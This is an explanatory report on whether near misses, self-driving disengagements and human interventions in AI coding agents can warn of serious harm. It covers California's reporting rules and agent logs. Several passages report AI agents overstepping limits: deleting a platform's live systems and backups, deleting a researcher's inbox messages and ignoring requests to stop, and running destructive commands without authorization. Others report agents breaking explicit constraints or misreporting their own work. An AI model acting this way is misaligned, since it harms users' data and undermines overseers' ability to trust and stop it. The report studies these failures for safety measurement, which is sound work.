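# AI near-miss and disengagement records as leading indicators of risk

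## What near misses and disengagements are, and why they might warn of harm

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, thanks to a safeguard or luck. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies collect reports of near misses to fix faults before someone gets hurt. Companies that run self-driving cars or AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own in other software or the physical world) now gather similar records, often automatically, of events such as a test driver grabbing the wheel, a programmer refusing a command or a filter blocking an action. Researchers and regulators want to know whether the number of such events can be used to predict serious accidents.

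One such event took place in Texas in June 2025, just after Tesla began giving rides in 10 to 20 robotaxis with a human safety monitor in the front passenger seat. A delivery truck ahead of one car started to back up, and the monitor pressed a button to stop the car. The Star's *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025) lists this among several incidents that people filmed in the first days of the service.

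Blocked commands seldom make the news, so the closest public examples from software agents tend to combine a near miss with real harm. On 26 February 2026 Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, deleted the live systems behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, along with the database and its automatic backups. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, the platform went offline with two and a half years of data at risk, and Amazon Web Services, the hosting company, reportedly restored a copy later. The outage was real harm, but the permanent loss of the data was a near miss because the hosting company could still recover a copy.

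### Takeovers, interventions and flags

Many self-driving test vehicles carry a safety driver, a person whose job is to take over when the automation fails. Under California's former reporting rule, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous driving because the technology failed or safety required it. Companies also use the word more loosely. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it means any switch out of automated mode, whatever the reason.

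An intervention is any human act that stops, refuses or corrects what an AI system is doing or about to do. Examples include the robotaxi monitor's button press and a programmer's refusal of a coding agent's request to delete a folder. A flagged episode is a stretch of an agent's work that an automated monitor marked as possibly dangerous or against instructions, which requires no human at the time.

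Any of these can occur without a near miss, since drivers take over out of caution and monitors flag harmless work. Google's self-driving project made an early measurement of how often takeovers prevented contact. Over a reporting period that covered parts of 2014 and 2015, its drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times. The company replayed those events in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the driver. Fortune (2016) reported that the car would have touched something in 13 of them. Google's software would have been at fault in ten, and another driver's recklessness would have caused the other three. About four in five safety takeovers would therefore have ended without contact even if the driver had not intervened. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, applied the same method to 6.1 million miles of driving and published the simulated contacts alongside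 the real ones. The method is limited because engineers must assume how other road users would have behaved if the driver had not taken over.

A count of events should also be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred, such as miles driven or agent sessions run. Chris Urmson, who headed engineering on the Google project, reported that 8 of the 13 simulated contacts occurred in about 53,000 miles during 2014 and the other 5 in about 370,000 miles during 2015 (reprinted in Robohub, 2016). The count fell by less than half, but the rate fell about elevenfold, from one simulated contact every 6,600 miles to one every 74,000.

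Urmson called the trend encouraging, which makes sense if simulated contacts are a leading indicator, meaning a measure that changes before the rate of serious harm does and so can warn of it. The thirteen events, two of which involved traffic cones, show that the cars got better at avoiding the kind of contact the simulator could detect, but they don't establish that such contacts are a leading indicator.

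### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on industrial safety research to place near misses partway along a four-stage sequence. The table gives the paper's definitions and examples of each stage, with the corresponding term from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions several governments and databases have adopted.

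| Stage | Meaning | Example from Wei and Heim | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Conditions or capabilities that enable a system to cause harm | A dangerous capability in a model | AI hazard |
| Situation | A hazard exposed to an environment where it could cause harm | A publicly deployed model with that capability | AI hazard |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A model makes a political deepfake, and social media platforms remove it before it spreads | AI hazard |
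| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | A model generates a cyberweapon, and attackers use it | AI incident |

In the robotaxi case, the hazard would be driving software that reacts too late to a reversing truck. Putting that software on a street with delivery trucks creates the situation, and a collision would have been the harm event. The monitor's button press marks a near miss if the car would otherwise have hit the truck, but an unneeded intervention if the car was about to brake by itself. A video cannot show for certain which it was.

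Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents". They separate the two because an issue, which has not yet come close to hurting anyone, is found only if someone looks for it, for instance by red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), while an incident becomes visible once the system interacts with its surroundings. A near miss is therefore the earliest stage at which there is an event to count. However, the model's developer may not be the one who sees it. In Wei and Heim's deepfake example, the safeguard belonged to the social media platforms, so the developer might never learn that a near miss had taken place.

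The OECD mainly distinguishes between actual and potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. The term AI hazard covers events and conditions, arising in the same ways, that "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. The paper explicitly classes near misses as hazards, a category that also includes conditions that have produced no event.

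Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), a page of the organisation's media-based incident monitor, covers a robotaxi that narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. It classes the event as an AI hazard because no injury or damage followed. Under Wei and Heim's definition, the event is a near miss and therefore an incident. They wrote about general-purpose AI and excluded driving software, but their definition applies easily here. Someone who downloads only the "incidents" from the OECD's monitor will get almost no near misses, because the monitor is designed to class them as hazards.

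The OECD's labels come from an AI system that does not apply them consistently. In July 2025 Business Insider described five rides in Tesla's Austin robotaxis during which humans had to intervene three times, once when a car tried to enter a one-way street the wrong way. On OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025), one copy of that article has the label "AI Hazard" and the copy from the magazine's Dutch edition has the label "AI Incident", although the facts and the definition were the same for both.

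Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split across the field. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which matters more for counting than for law. An agent that tries a forbidden command forty times in an hour could count as one near miss or forty. Comparing two organisations' totals means little unless both count repeated failures the same way.

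### Why people want to count them

Near misses are appealing as warning signs mainly because they happen more often than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and under 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Safety managers have long used such ratios, most famously in the accident triangle, which shows a few serious accidents above a broad base of minor ones.

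Suppose the ratio of 300 to 1 holds, a fleet averages 300 near misses and one serious accident a year, and the danger then doubles. Two accidents in the next year would not prove that the danger had risen, since a fleet that still averaged one would have two or more in about a quarter of all years. A rise from 300 near misses to 600 would be much stronger evidence because, if the events are independent, chance alone seldom moves a count of 300 by more than about 35. The change would show in the near-miss record within weeks but might take many years to show in the accident record. This reasoning assumes that the two rates double together.

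People can also learn from near misses without anyone being harmed. Kris Shrishak, a technology researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made this central to an early case for collecting them, *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023). Shrishak objected that existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports, which does nothing to prevent incidents. A record of a near miss would show how somebody prevented a serious incident, and others could copy the remedy. Shrishak wanted developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to report and share such events, with aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting as the model.

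Shrishak's argument is about learning from individual cases, which doesn't require complete data. One honest report of a blocked deletion is useful even if a thousand others go unreported. Warnings based on numbers require much better data, but Shrishak's proposal did not depend on them.

In a hospital or a cockpit, a near miss usually enters the files because a person noticed it and wrote it down. An AI agent, by contrast, can leave a log of every command it issued, including those that no human read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists these activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as the material investigators need. Companies already use software to check this material. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of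 stored logs. In principle, a company could find near misses that nobody involved knew about.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI like those that mature high-risk industries use as part of incident detection. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents had effects that people could notice. If a monitor misses a near miss, there is no injured party to report it, so automated records of near misses may well have larger gaps than automated records of failures.

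### Three conditions for a warning

A count of near misses works as a leading indicator only under three conditions. The near misses must share causes with the serious accidents. The conditional accident probability, which is the chance that a near miss of a given kind ends in serious harm, must be stable. And the capture rate, the share of near misses that enter the record, must be known or at least constant. A small formula shows where each condition does its work:

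$$a \approx \frac{r}{c}\,p + b$$

Here *a* is the rate of serious accidents per unit of exposure, *r* the rate of recorded near misses, *c* the capture rate and *p* the conditional accident probability. The last term, *b*, is the rate of serious accidents from causes that produce no near misses of the recorded kind. Suppose a fleet records 60 near misses per million miles, which is half of the number that occur. The actual rate is then 120 per million miles. If one in a thousand ends in a serious accident, near misses account for 0.12 serious accidents per million miles, and *a* is 0.12 plus *b*.

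If most serious accidents belong to *b*, the near-miss count can fall to zero without reducing the danger. For example, two of Google's simulated contacts were with traffic cones. Teaching the cars to recognise cones would have lowered the number of simulated contacts, but it need not have changed the chance of misjudging a child who steps off the kerb. A near-miss count is a warning about its own kind of accident. Using it as a warning about other kinds requires evidence that the same weakness causes both.

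Forecasting accidents from error counts assumes that *p*, the probability that an error leads to an accident, stays the same. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025) describes at least four reported crashes with safety monitors on board. Tesla planned to remove the monitors later. If, for example, a monitor caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors and the remaining safeguards would catch only 90, removing the monitor would multiply accidents by ten, even though the software made as many errors per mile as before. A forecast that used the old value of *p* would then be too low by a factor of ten.

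Near-miss counts can show a trend in risk only if **the capture rate**, the share of events that get reported, **is known or constant**. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for American aviation and states that its reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. More reports in a given year may mean that flying became more dangerous, or that workers trusted the system more. Shrishak held this system up as a model for learning, but by NASA's own account it does not meet this condition.

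Other records are more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, and an analyst who trusts that figure can divide the reported count by 0.91 to estimate the true number. If the share reported is unknown but steady, an analyst can't calculate the true number but can still track the trend. The planned change in Austin would make even the trend unusable, because a car without a monitor adds nothing to a record made up of button presses. The count could drop to zero while the cars kept making the same mistakes.

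## How California counted self-driving disengagements until 2026

From 2014, California required every company that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report its disengagements once a year. The last annual release came out in February 2026, and new rules ended the series two months later. Journalists and companies often reduced a year's report to one number, miles per disengagement, and treated it as a measure of safety. That number depended heavily on how companies chose to record and report takeovers.

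### From the road to the table

When a test car drifts towards the edge of its lane, the software may detect a fault and alert the safety driver, who takes the wheel. The annual reports for 2015 to 2017 included the time drivers took to take over after an alert, and the studies reviewed in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) put the average between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds. The driver may also notice the drift and steer before the software detects anything. A takeover started by the software points to a fault it could recognise, but when the driver starts one, the software may have missed a fault or the driver may just have been nervous.

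The manufacturer then had to decide whether the event met the definition in section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. Any switch out of autonomous mode after a detected failure of the technology counted, but a driver's takeover without one counted only when safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a car with no driver, a switch counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. A routine takeover at the end of a planned route did not count. The drifting car is harder to classify, because the driver corrected it before anyone could see whether safety required the takeover.

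For each disengagement a company counted, its annual report gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, whether the car could operate without one, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. It also described the cause in plain language. The company separately listed each car's autonomous miles for each month. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024), the published files also give the date, permit number and vehicle identification number. They have no field for the car's speed, its distance from other road users or what would have happened without the takeover.

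Ward analysed the reports for 2023, in which 21 manufacturers recorded 6,584 disengagements but used only 312 different descriptions. Companies generally reused their own templates. In one description, the driver judged that the car was too close to the lane boundary, the root cause was given as "object, lane detection or other issue", and the road was dry. An engineer might learn from this which part of the software to examine, but couldn't tell a near miss with a parked truck from a slightly untidy turn. Ward cites researchers who tried to build simulator scenarios from reports up to 2022 and found that many lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the event. Google could replay its takeovers using its own logs, but outsiders didn't have those logs.

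The reports were also slow to appear. Each covered the twelve months to 30 November and was due at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) by 1 January. The last set became public on 20 February 2026, so a takeover on 1 December 2024 took almost fifteen months to reach the public. A company could spot a bad month in its own logs straight away, but the published reports were of little use to anyone else as an early warning.

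Studies disagree about whether humans or the automated systems started most disengagements. Song and colleagues cite a study in which humans started 25% of the sampled disengagements, while Ward cites one, with data up to 2020, in which test drivers started 80%. The studies covered different periods, and until 2018 some companies did not clearly separate disengagements started by humans from those started by the system.

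### Takeovers that ended in crashes

California also required a separate report on every collision, and Song and colleagues used these to check the annual counts. They read 233 collision reports from before 2020 and kept the 168 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement just before it. Of these crashes, 41 involved a disengagement. Some of those 41 disengagements were missing from the annual reports, so the capture rate was below 100% even for takeovers that ended in a collision, which are presumably the hardest to overlook.

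The 41 disengagements also show how much the definition depended on the judgment of whoever applied it. Nineteen (46%) were precautions by the operator, and 16 (39%) were reactions to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned parts of a test and one was an operator error. Song and colleagues attributed none to a fault in perception, hardware or software. They had to devise these categories themselves because the DMV prescribed no terms for causes. Another reader might well call an unwanted movement a software fault. In the cases involving reckless road users, the reports did not always make clear whether the car or the driver had reacted.

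Whether a precautionary takeover counted as a disengagement under section 227.50 depended on the meaning of "required." The word could mean that a crash was likely, or that a careful driver would not have waited to find out. Both readings are defensible, but a company that counted only takeovers where a crash was likely would have reported fewer events for the same driving.

### Apple's two ways of counting

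Apple used both a broad and a narrow count within a single reporting year. It told the DMV in a letter, reported by AppleInsider, that its cars had driven 24,604 autonomous miles between April 2017 and June 2018, with 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements. That is 76,557 events, or one every 0.32 miles. From July 2018 Apple counted only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It then had one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). Better software cannot plausibly explain this more than 6,000-fold increase in the distance between reported events.

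MacRumors compared one disengagement every 2,005 miles with one every 1.1 miles "if the full data is counted". The 1.1-mile figure mixes the two counting methods. 9to5Mac gives Apple's rate for 2018 as 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Fortune (2021) puts the year's mileage at almost 80,000, so Apple must have reported about 70,000 disengagements. Apple's cars drove at most 24,604 of those miles before July, under the broad count. They drove the rest, more than two-thirds, under the narrow count, which would have added only about 30 disengagements at one every 2,005 miles. Nearly all the disengagements therefore came from the broad count and most of the miles from the narrow one, so the cars never had a rate of one per 1.1 miles under either method.

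Apple had some reason to call its earlier count "over-inclusive", since the law did not require a report every time a driver touched the brake, and that count probably included too many events. But the law did cover detected failures of the technology, whether or not they were dangerous. The later count, limited to events that might have led to harm or a violation, may have left some of those failures out. Apple told the regulator about the change, which distinguishes this case from deliberate manipulation.

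The switch also made the 2018 and 2019 figures hard to compare. Fortune reports 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles for 2019, one every 118 miles, and 130 in 18,805 miles for 2020, one every 145. The 2019 result is a hundred times better than the blended figure for 2018 but seventeen times worse than the narrow one. The change from 118 to 145 miles, which Fortune took as a sign of better technology, may be due to chance. With so few disengagements, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed.

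### Why miles per disengagement cannot rank companies

The Robot Report's table of the 2018 filings listed Waymo at 11,017 miles per disengagement, GM Cruise at 5,205 and Zoox at 1,923. Waymo (2019) publicised its figure as a 50% reduction in its disengagement rate and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. Zoox's figure comes from 16 disengagements in 30,764 miles. If those events were independent, its long-run figure could plausibly have been between about 1,200 and 3,400 miles.

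More data would have narrowed that range, but the comparison would still have been unfair because the companies drove in different places. A small experiment at the University of California San Diego gives an idea of how much driving conditions can affect the results. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of one self-driving electric cart on two mail routes across the campus, with the same safety driver making every intervention. The cart averaged 414 metres between interventions in the summer of 2019 and 283 metres in the autumn, when students were moving in and classes began. The researchers attributed the drop to busier paths and roads, although software updates may have contributed. A company that moved its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre could expect a much larger change.

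Disengagement counts also depend on a company's test aims and its instructions to drivers. Some companies deliberately injected faults to test how a car would respond, and early reports included the resulting disengagements. Apple described its approach as conservative because its system could not yet operate in all conditions. A driver told to take over at the slightest doubt will disengage the system more often than one who waits, and will probably prevent more crashes.

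In the invented example below, system A makes half as many dangerous errors as system B on every kind of road. Each company tests for 100,000 miles, and its drivers catch every dangerous error. Company A tests mostly in the city and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, so they make four precautionary takeovers for each necessary one. Google's early replays showed roughly the same ratio. Company B tests mostly in the suburbs, and its drivers make one precautionary takeover for each necessary one.

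| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per 100,000 city miles | 20 | 40 |
| Dangerous errors per 100,000 suburban miles | 5 | 10 |
| City miles driven | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Suburban miles driven | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Dangerous errors during the tests | 17 | 16 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 68 | 16 |
| Disengagements reported | 85 | 32 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,176 | 3,125 |

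The choice of roads alone gives the safer system a slightly higher number of dangerous errors. Adding the precautionary takeovers makes it look almost three times worse than its rival. Outsiders could not correct for the difference in roads, because companies had to report the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so the number of takeovers per mile of street could not be calculated.

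The record could also leave out the most reliable cars, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service. If a company moved its most reliable cars into commercial service and kept testing new software or testing in new cities, its reported disengagement rate could worsen while its fleet as a whole improved. The exemption covered a lot of driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In the last reporting year, test driving by all companies totaled just over 9 million miles.

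### Compliance data read as evaluation

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat these problems as an example of a general mistake. People take data that a regulator or operator collected to monitor a system and use them as though they were designed to compare systems. Even accurate data may not support that comparison.

The paper looks at three sources of evidence on self-driving cars. California's disengagement reports describe each company's testing but can't establish which company is safer. The federal crash reports collected by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration are useful for spotting incidents, but they may be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and they lack the mileage needed to calculate rates. Lin and colleagues rate retrospective studies more highly because these relate crashes to exposure. One such study compared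 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The findings of such a study apply only to the places and conditions it matched.

They name five ways in which a measurement can fail to fit a claim, and California's figures had all five problems:

- Construct: the event is not the capability in question. A takeover may reflect a cautious driver rather than an unsafe car.
- Exposure: the opportunities for the event are undefined or differ between systems, as when miles carry no road type.
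- Domain: the systems operated in different conditions, such as city centres and suburbs.
- Capture: the organisations recorded events differently, as Apple did before and after July 2018.
- Governance: the party that holds the data has an interest in the result.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the conditions under which data would support a particular claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and then specifies the outcome that represents it, the exposure, the operating conditions, how events enter the data, what the system is being compared with and who can check the work. Lin and colleagues want developers and regulators to settle this before deployment, because nobody can recover exposure data that was never logged. They would keep operators involved, since operators usually hold the only complete logs, but ask for open methods, outside audits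 and independent replication where possible.

This position paper offers no new data or safety estimates, and it leaves open how well the contract would carry over to other kinds of AI. It also does not specify how closely two fleets' conditions must match for a comparison to be fair, and most real disputes would start there. A company could fill in every line of such a contract and still make a poor comparison, although readers could more easily see why.

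Lin and colleagues write mainly about comparisons between systems, but a leading indicator can be useful within a single fleet. Waymo's halved rate could reflect real progress even if the gap between Waymo and Zoox is meaningless. However, outsiders could not tell from the annual reports whether a fleet's routes, instructions and counting rule had stayed the same from year to year.

### The last release and the new rules

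The final annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), covered December 2024 to November 2025. In it, the department warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports excluded private roads, testing in other states, simulation and simpler driver-assistance systems. According to the State Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of the test miles were driverless. Nearly half of the mileage therefore had no safety driver to take over, so a statewide figure for miles per disengagement would have combined disengagements with and without a safety driver, which are quite different events.

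New rules followed on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department accepted manufacturers' argument that many disengagements were discretionary or routine. The argument was sound, though it came from the companies being measured. The department also described the old rule as covering "any deactivation", including routine ones, which is broader than the wording of section 227.50. If the department read its own rule that way, differences between companies' counts are to be expected.

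Four new measures replace the disengagement count, and the permit and level of automation determine which ones apply. Cars at Levels 3 to 5 drive themselves, but only Level 3 cars need a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the deployment duties.

| Measure | What counts | Testing permits | Deployment permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving | With a safety driver, monthly | Level 3, quarterly |
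| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver at the scene or remotely | Without a driver | Levels 4 and 5, quarterly |
| Miles travelled | Miles in autonomous mode on public roads | With or without a driver, monthly | All levels, quarterly |
| Hard braking | A loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, from braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | With or without a driver, monthly | No regular reports; companies submit 12 months of data when they apply for the permit |

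The braking threshold is a speed loss of nearly 7 mph, at a deceleration of just over half the acceleration of gravity. Companies with any type of permit must also send the state their crash reports, and police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The testing duties in the table begin 120 days after the rules took effect, which is late August 2026 at the earliest.

### What the new measures fix

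Hard braking is the clearest improvement. A computer can find every qualifying event in the car's data, so the count doesn't depend on how nervous the driver is or how the company interprets "required". Companies must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* includes the answer "no recognized object", which should help to identify cars that brake for no reason. Hard braking is also plausibly linked to harm, since 62% of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied were rear-end collisions, but this doesn't establish that it predicts crashes.

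Hard-braking reports still have two large gaps. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake, so one of the most dangerous errors can leave no braking event to report. The 35 mph threshold also excludes most of the streets where people walk. The department chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because a lower threshold would have included harmless manoeuvres. Yet the reports will contain nothing from local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, where the department restricts heavy driverless trucks in the same rules, citing the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores.

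According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV used to learn of stalled cars only through news reports and social media, as it did when a power cut in San Francisco stopped Waymo's cars in December 2025. Companies must now report each immobilization, including how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips after the power cut, so any that set off again without a human driver would not count, however long they had blocked the road.

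System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements, and much of the old ambiguity remains. Companies must now assign each failure to a set category, such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users, and give its coordinates, which should make descriptions easier to compare. But someone at the company still has to judge whether the driver took over because of a malfunction. If working software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver steps in, one company may call the misjudgment a malfunction, while another may call the takeover a precaution.

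The narrower definition removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove informative events. Song and colleagues attributed none of the 41 takeovers before crashes to a system fault. Unless companies classified them differently, at most the three unwanted movements would clearly have qualified as system failures. The state would still receive the crash reports, but not reports of similar takeovers that ended without a crash, which are the near misses a leading indicator would need.

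The records now cover deployed cars, which fixes one of the worst faults of the old system. But companies stop filing regular reports of hard braking, the most objective measure, once they move from testing to commercial service, when exposure can grow from thousands of miles to millions. Makers of privately owned cars may also leave out when and where a failure or immobilization happened.

Comparing companies will remain difficult because they will still test in different places and supply their own data. The rules require total miles but don't mention a breakdown by road type or speed limit, so an outsider can't work out how often a car brakes hard per mile driven on roads where hard braking is counted. Monthly reports make it easier to follow a single fleet if its routes and software are known, but they can't extend the old series, which ends on 30 November 2025. System-failure reports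 start about nine months later, so neither the old series nor the new reports appear to cover the takeovers in between.

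## What human interventions in AI agents' work record

A programmer can refuse an AI agent's request to run a command, interrupt the agent while it is working, or tell it to undo or redo something once it has finished. Like a safety driver's takeover, any of these interventions may reflect a near miss or only a preference, and the product's log seldom records which.

### Refusals, interruptions and corrections

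A person's refusal of an agent's request comes closest to a textbook near miss because the command never runs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One described an agent that asked to delete the C drive even though it was working in a confined environment. Refusing such a request marks a near miss only if the confinement would have failed.

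A log may record an intervention that came too late to prevent all the harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

Corrections are far more common than interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's work in response. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its output or reporting that something didn't work.

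Most of this friction has little to do with danger. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost effort or trust but suffered no irreversible damage. That figure is approximate because the AI model that graded severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. The more severe cases included agents that ran destructive commands without authorization.

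Tang and colleagues looked only for objections in the chat, so they did not count mistakes that developers silently repaired. They also found that the overall rate of episodes fell over time, while a growing share involved agents that broke an explicit constraint or misreported their own work. Those failures did not necessarily become more frequent, but a single count of all episodes would have hidden their growing share.

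The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. This isn't a human intervention, but it can prevent the same mistakes. For example, a user has less reason to interrupt an agent that asks before deleting a folder.

The logs contain little that would separate dangerous cases from the rest. Claude Code, the programming agent behind the DataTalks.Club deletion, can export a record of every permission decision, according to Anthropic's documentation. The record gives the type of tool, whether the answer was yes or no, and the source of the answer: a person who chose "No", a person who dismissed the prompt, or an automatic rule. It omits the text of the command unless the customer turns on a setting, and it has no field for the reason behind the decision. California's disengagement reports, by contrast, required a description of the cause.

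Software updates can change the count too. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some technical failures of the permission prompt as refusals by the user. A company that installed the update could have seen its recorded refusals fall even though its agents and staff behaved as before. Many developers keep no such record. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, only 20% said that they logged or audited the agents' actions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

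### What the count depends on

The number of interventions in a log depends on the people as much as on the agent:

$$I = E \times d \times n \times k + o$$

Here *I* is the number of logged interventions, *E* is the exposure, such as the number of actions an agent proposes, and *d* is the share of those actions that are dangerous. A person notices a dangerous action with probability *n* and, having noticed it, acts with probability *k*. The last term, *o*, is the number of interventions made for other reasons. The product of *n* and *k* is the capture rate for near misses that depend on a human, because a dangerous action enters this record only if someone notices it and stops it.

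The log alone therefore cannot show why a count fell. The agent may have become safer, which lowers *d*, or people may have stopped paying attention, which lowers *n*. The agent may also have become better at following instructions, so that people make fewer corrections unrelated to safety.

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 permission requests a month, of which 200 are dangerous. Staff notice 20% of the dangerous requests and refuse 90% of those, which makes 36 refusals. They also refuse 3,000 harmless requests because they want the work done differently, so the log contains 3,036 refusals. If the number of dangerous requests doubles, the total rises to 3,072. Nobody would notice this increase, because chance alone can easily move a count of this size by 100.

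A field for the reason for each refusal would help a great deal, because a rise from 36 to 72 refusals of dangerous requests would be easy to see. But if the number of dangerous requests doubled while staff grew used to clicking through and noticed only 10% of them, staff would still refuse 36, and even a perfectly labelled record would show no change.

The interruption rate also depends on the unit of exposure. The SWE-chat data contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, which are single operations such as editing a file or running a command. At nearly nine tool calls per prompt, interruptions in 4.5% of turns amount to roughly one for every 190 tool calls. If agents made twice as many tool calls per prompt, the rate per turn could double without any change in the rate per tool call.

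Yan's experiment helps to separate noticing overreach from acting on it. In one part, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. But only four people refused a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 refused a public post revealing that the user was travelling. Both requests appeared in plain language, so most people who allowed the phone call probably understood it and didn't mind. The log would show the phone call only as an approved action, although a researcher would classify it as overreach.

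### What Anthropic found in its own logs

The largest published measurement of these signals is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude classified the difficulty of the tasks and the reasons for pauses and interruptions.

New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Yet the share of sessions in which users automatically approved every action also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

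Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The company concedes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings push beginners towards approving actions one by one. Either way, interruptions partly replace refusals as users gain experience. Tracking only interruptions would therefore make trouble appear to nearly double, while tracking only refusals would probably make it appear to decline.

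Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is therefore more plausibly due to a better agent than to inattentive staff, although both can occur together. An agent can also complete its task and still delete something important, so a higher success rate doesn't show that it became safer. The intervention figure covers only one company's employees. It also isn't broken down by reason, so it can't show whether they stopped fewer dangerous actions.

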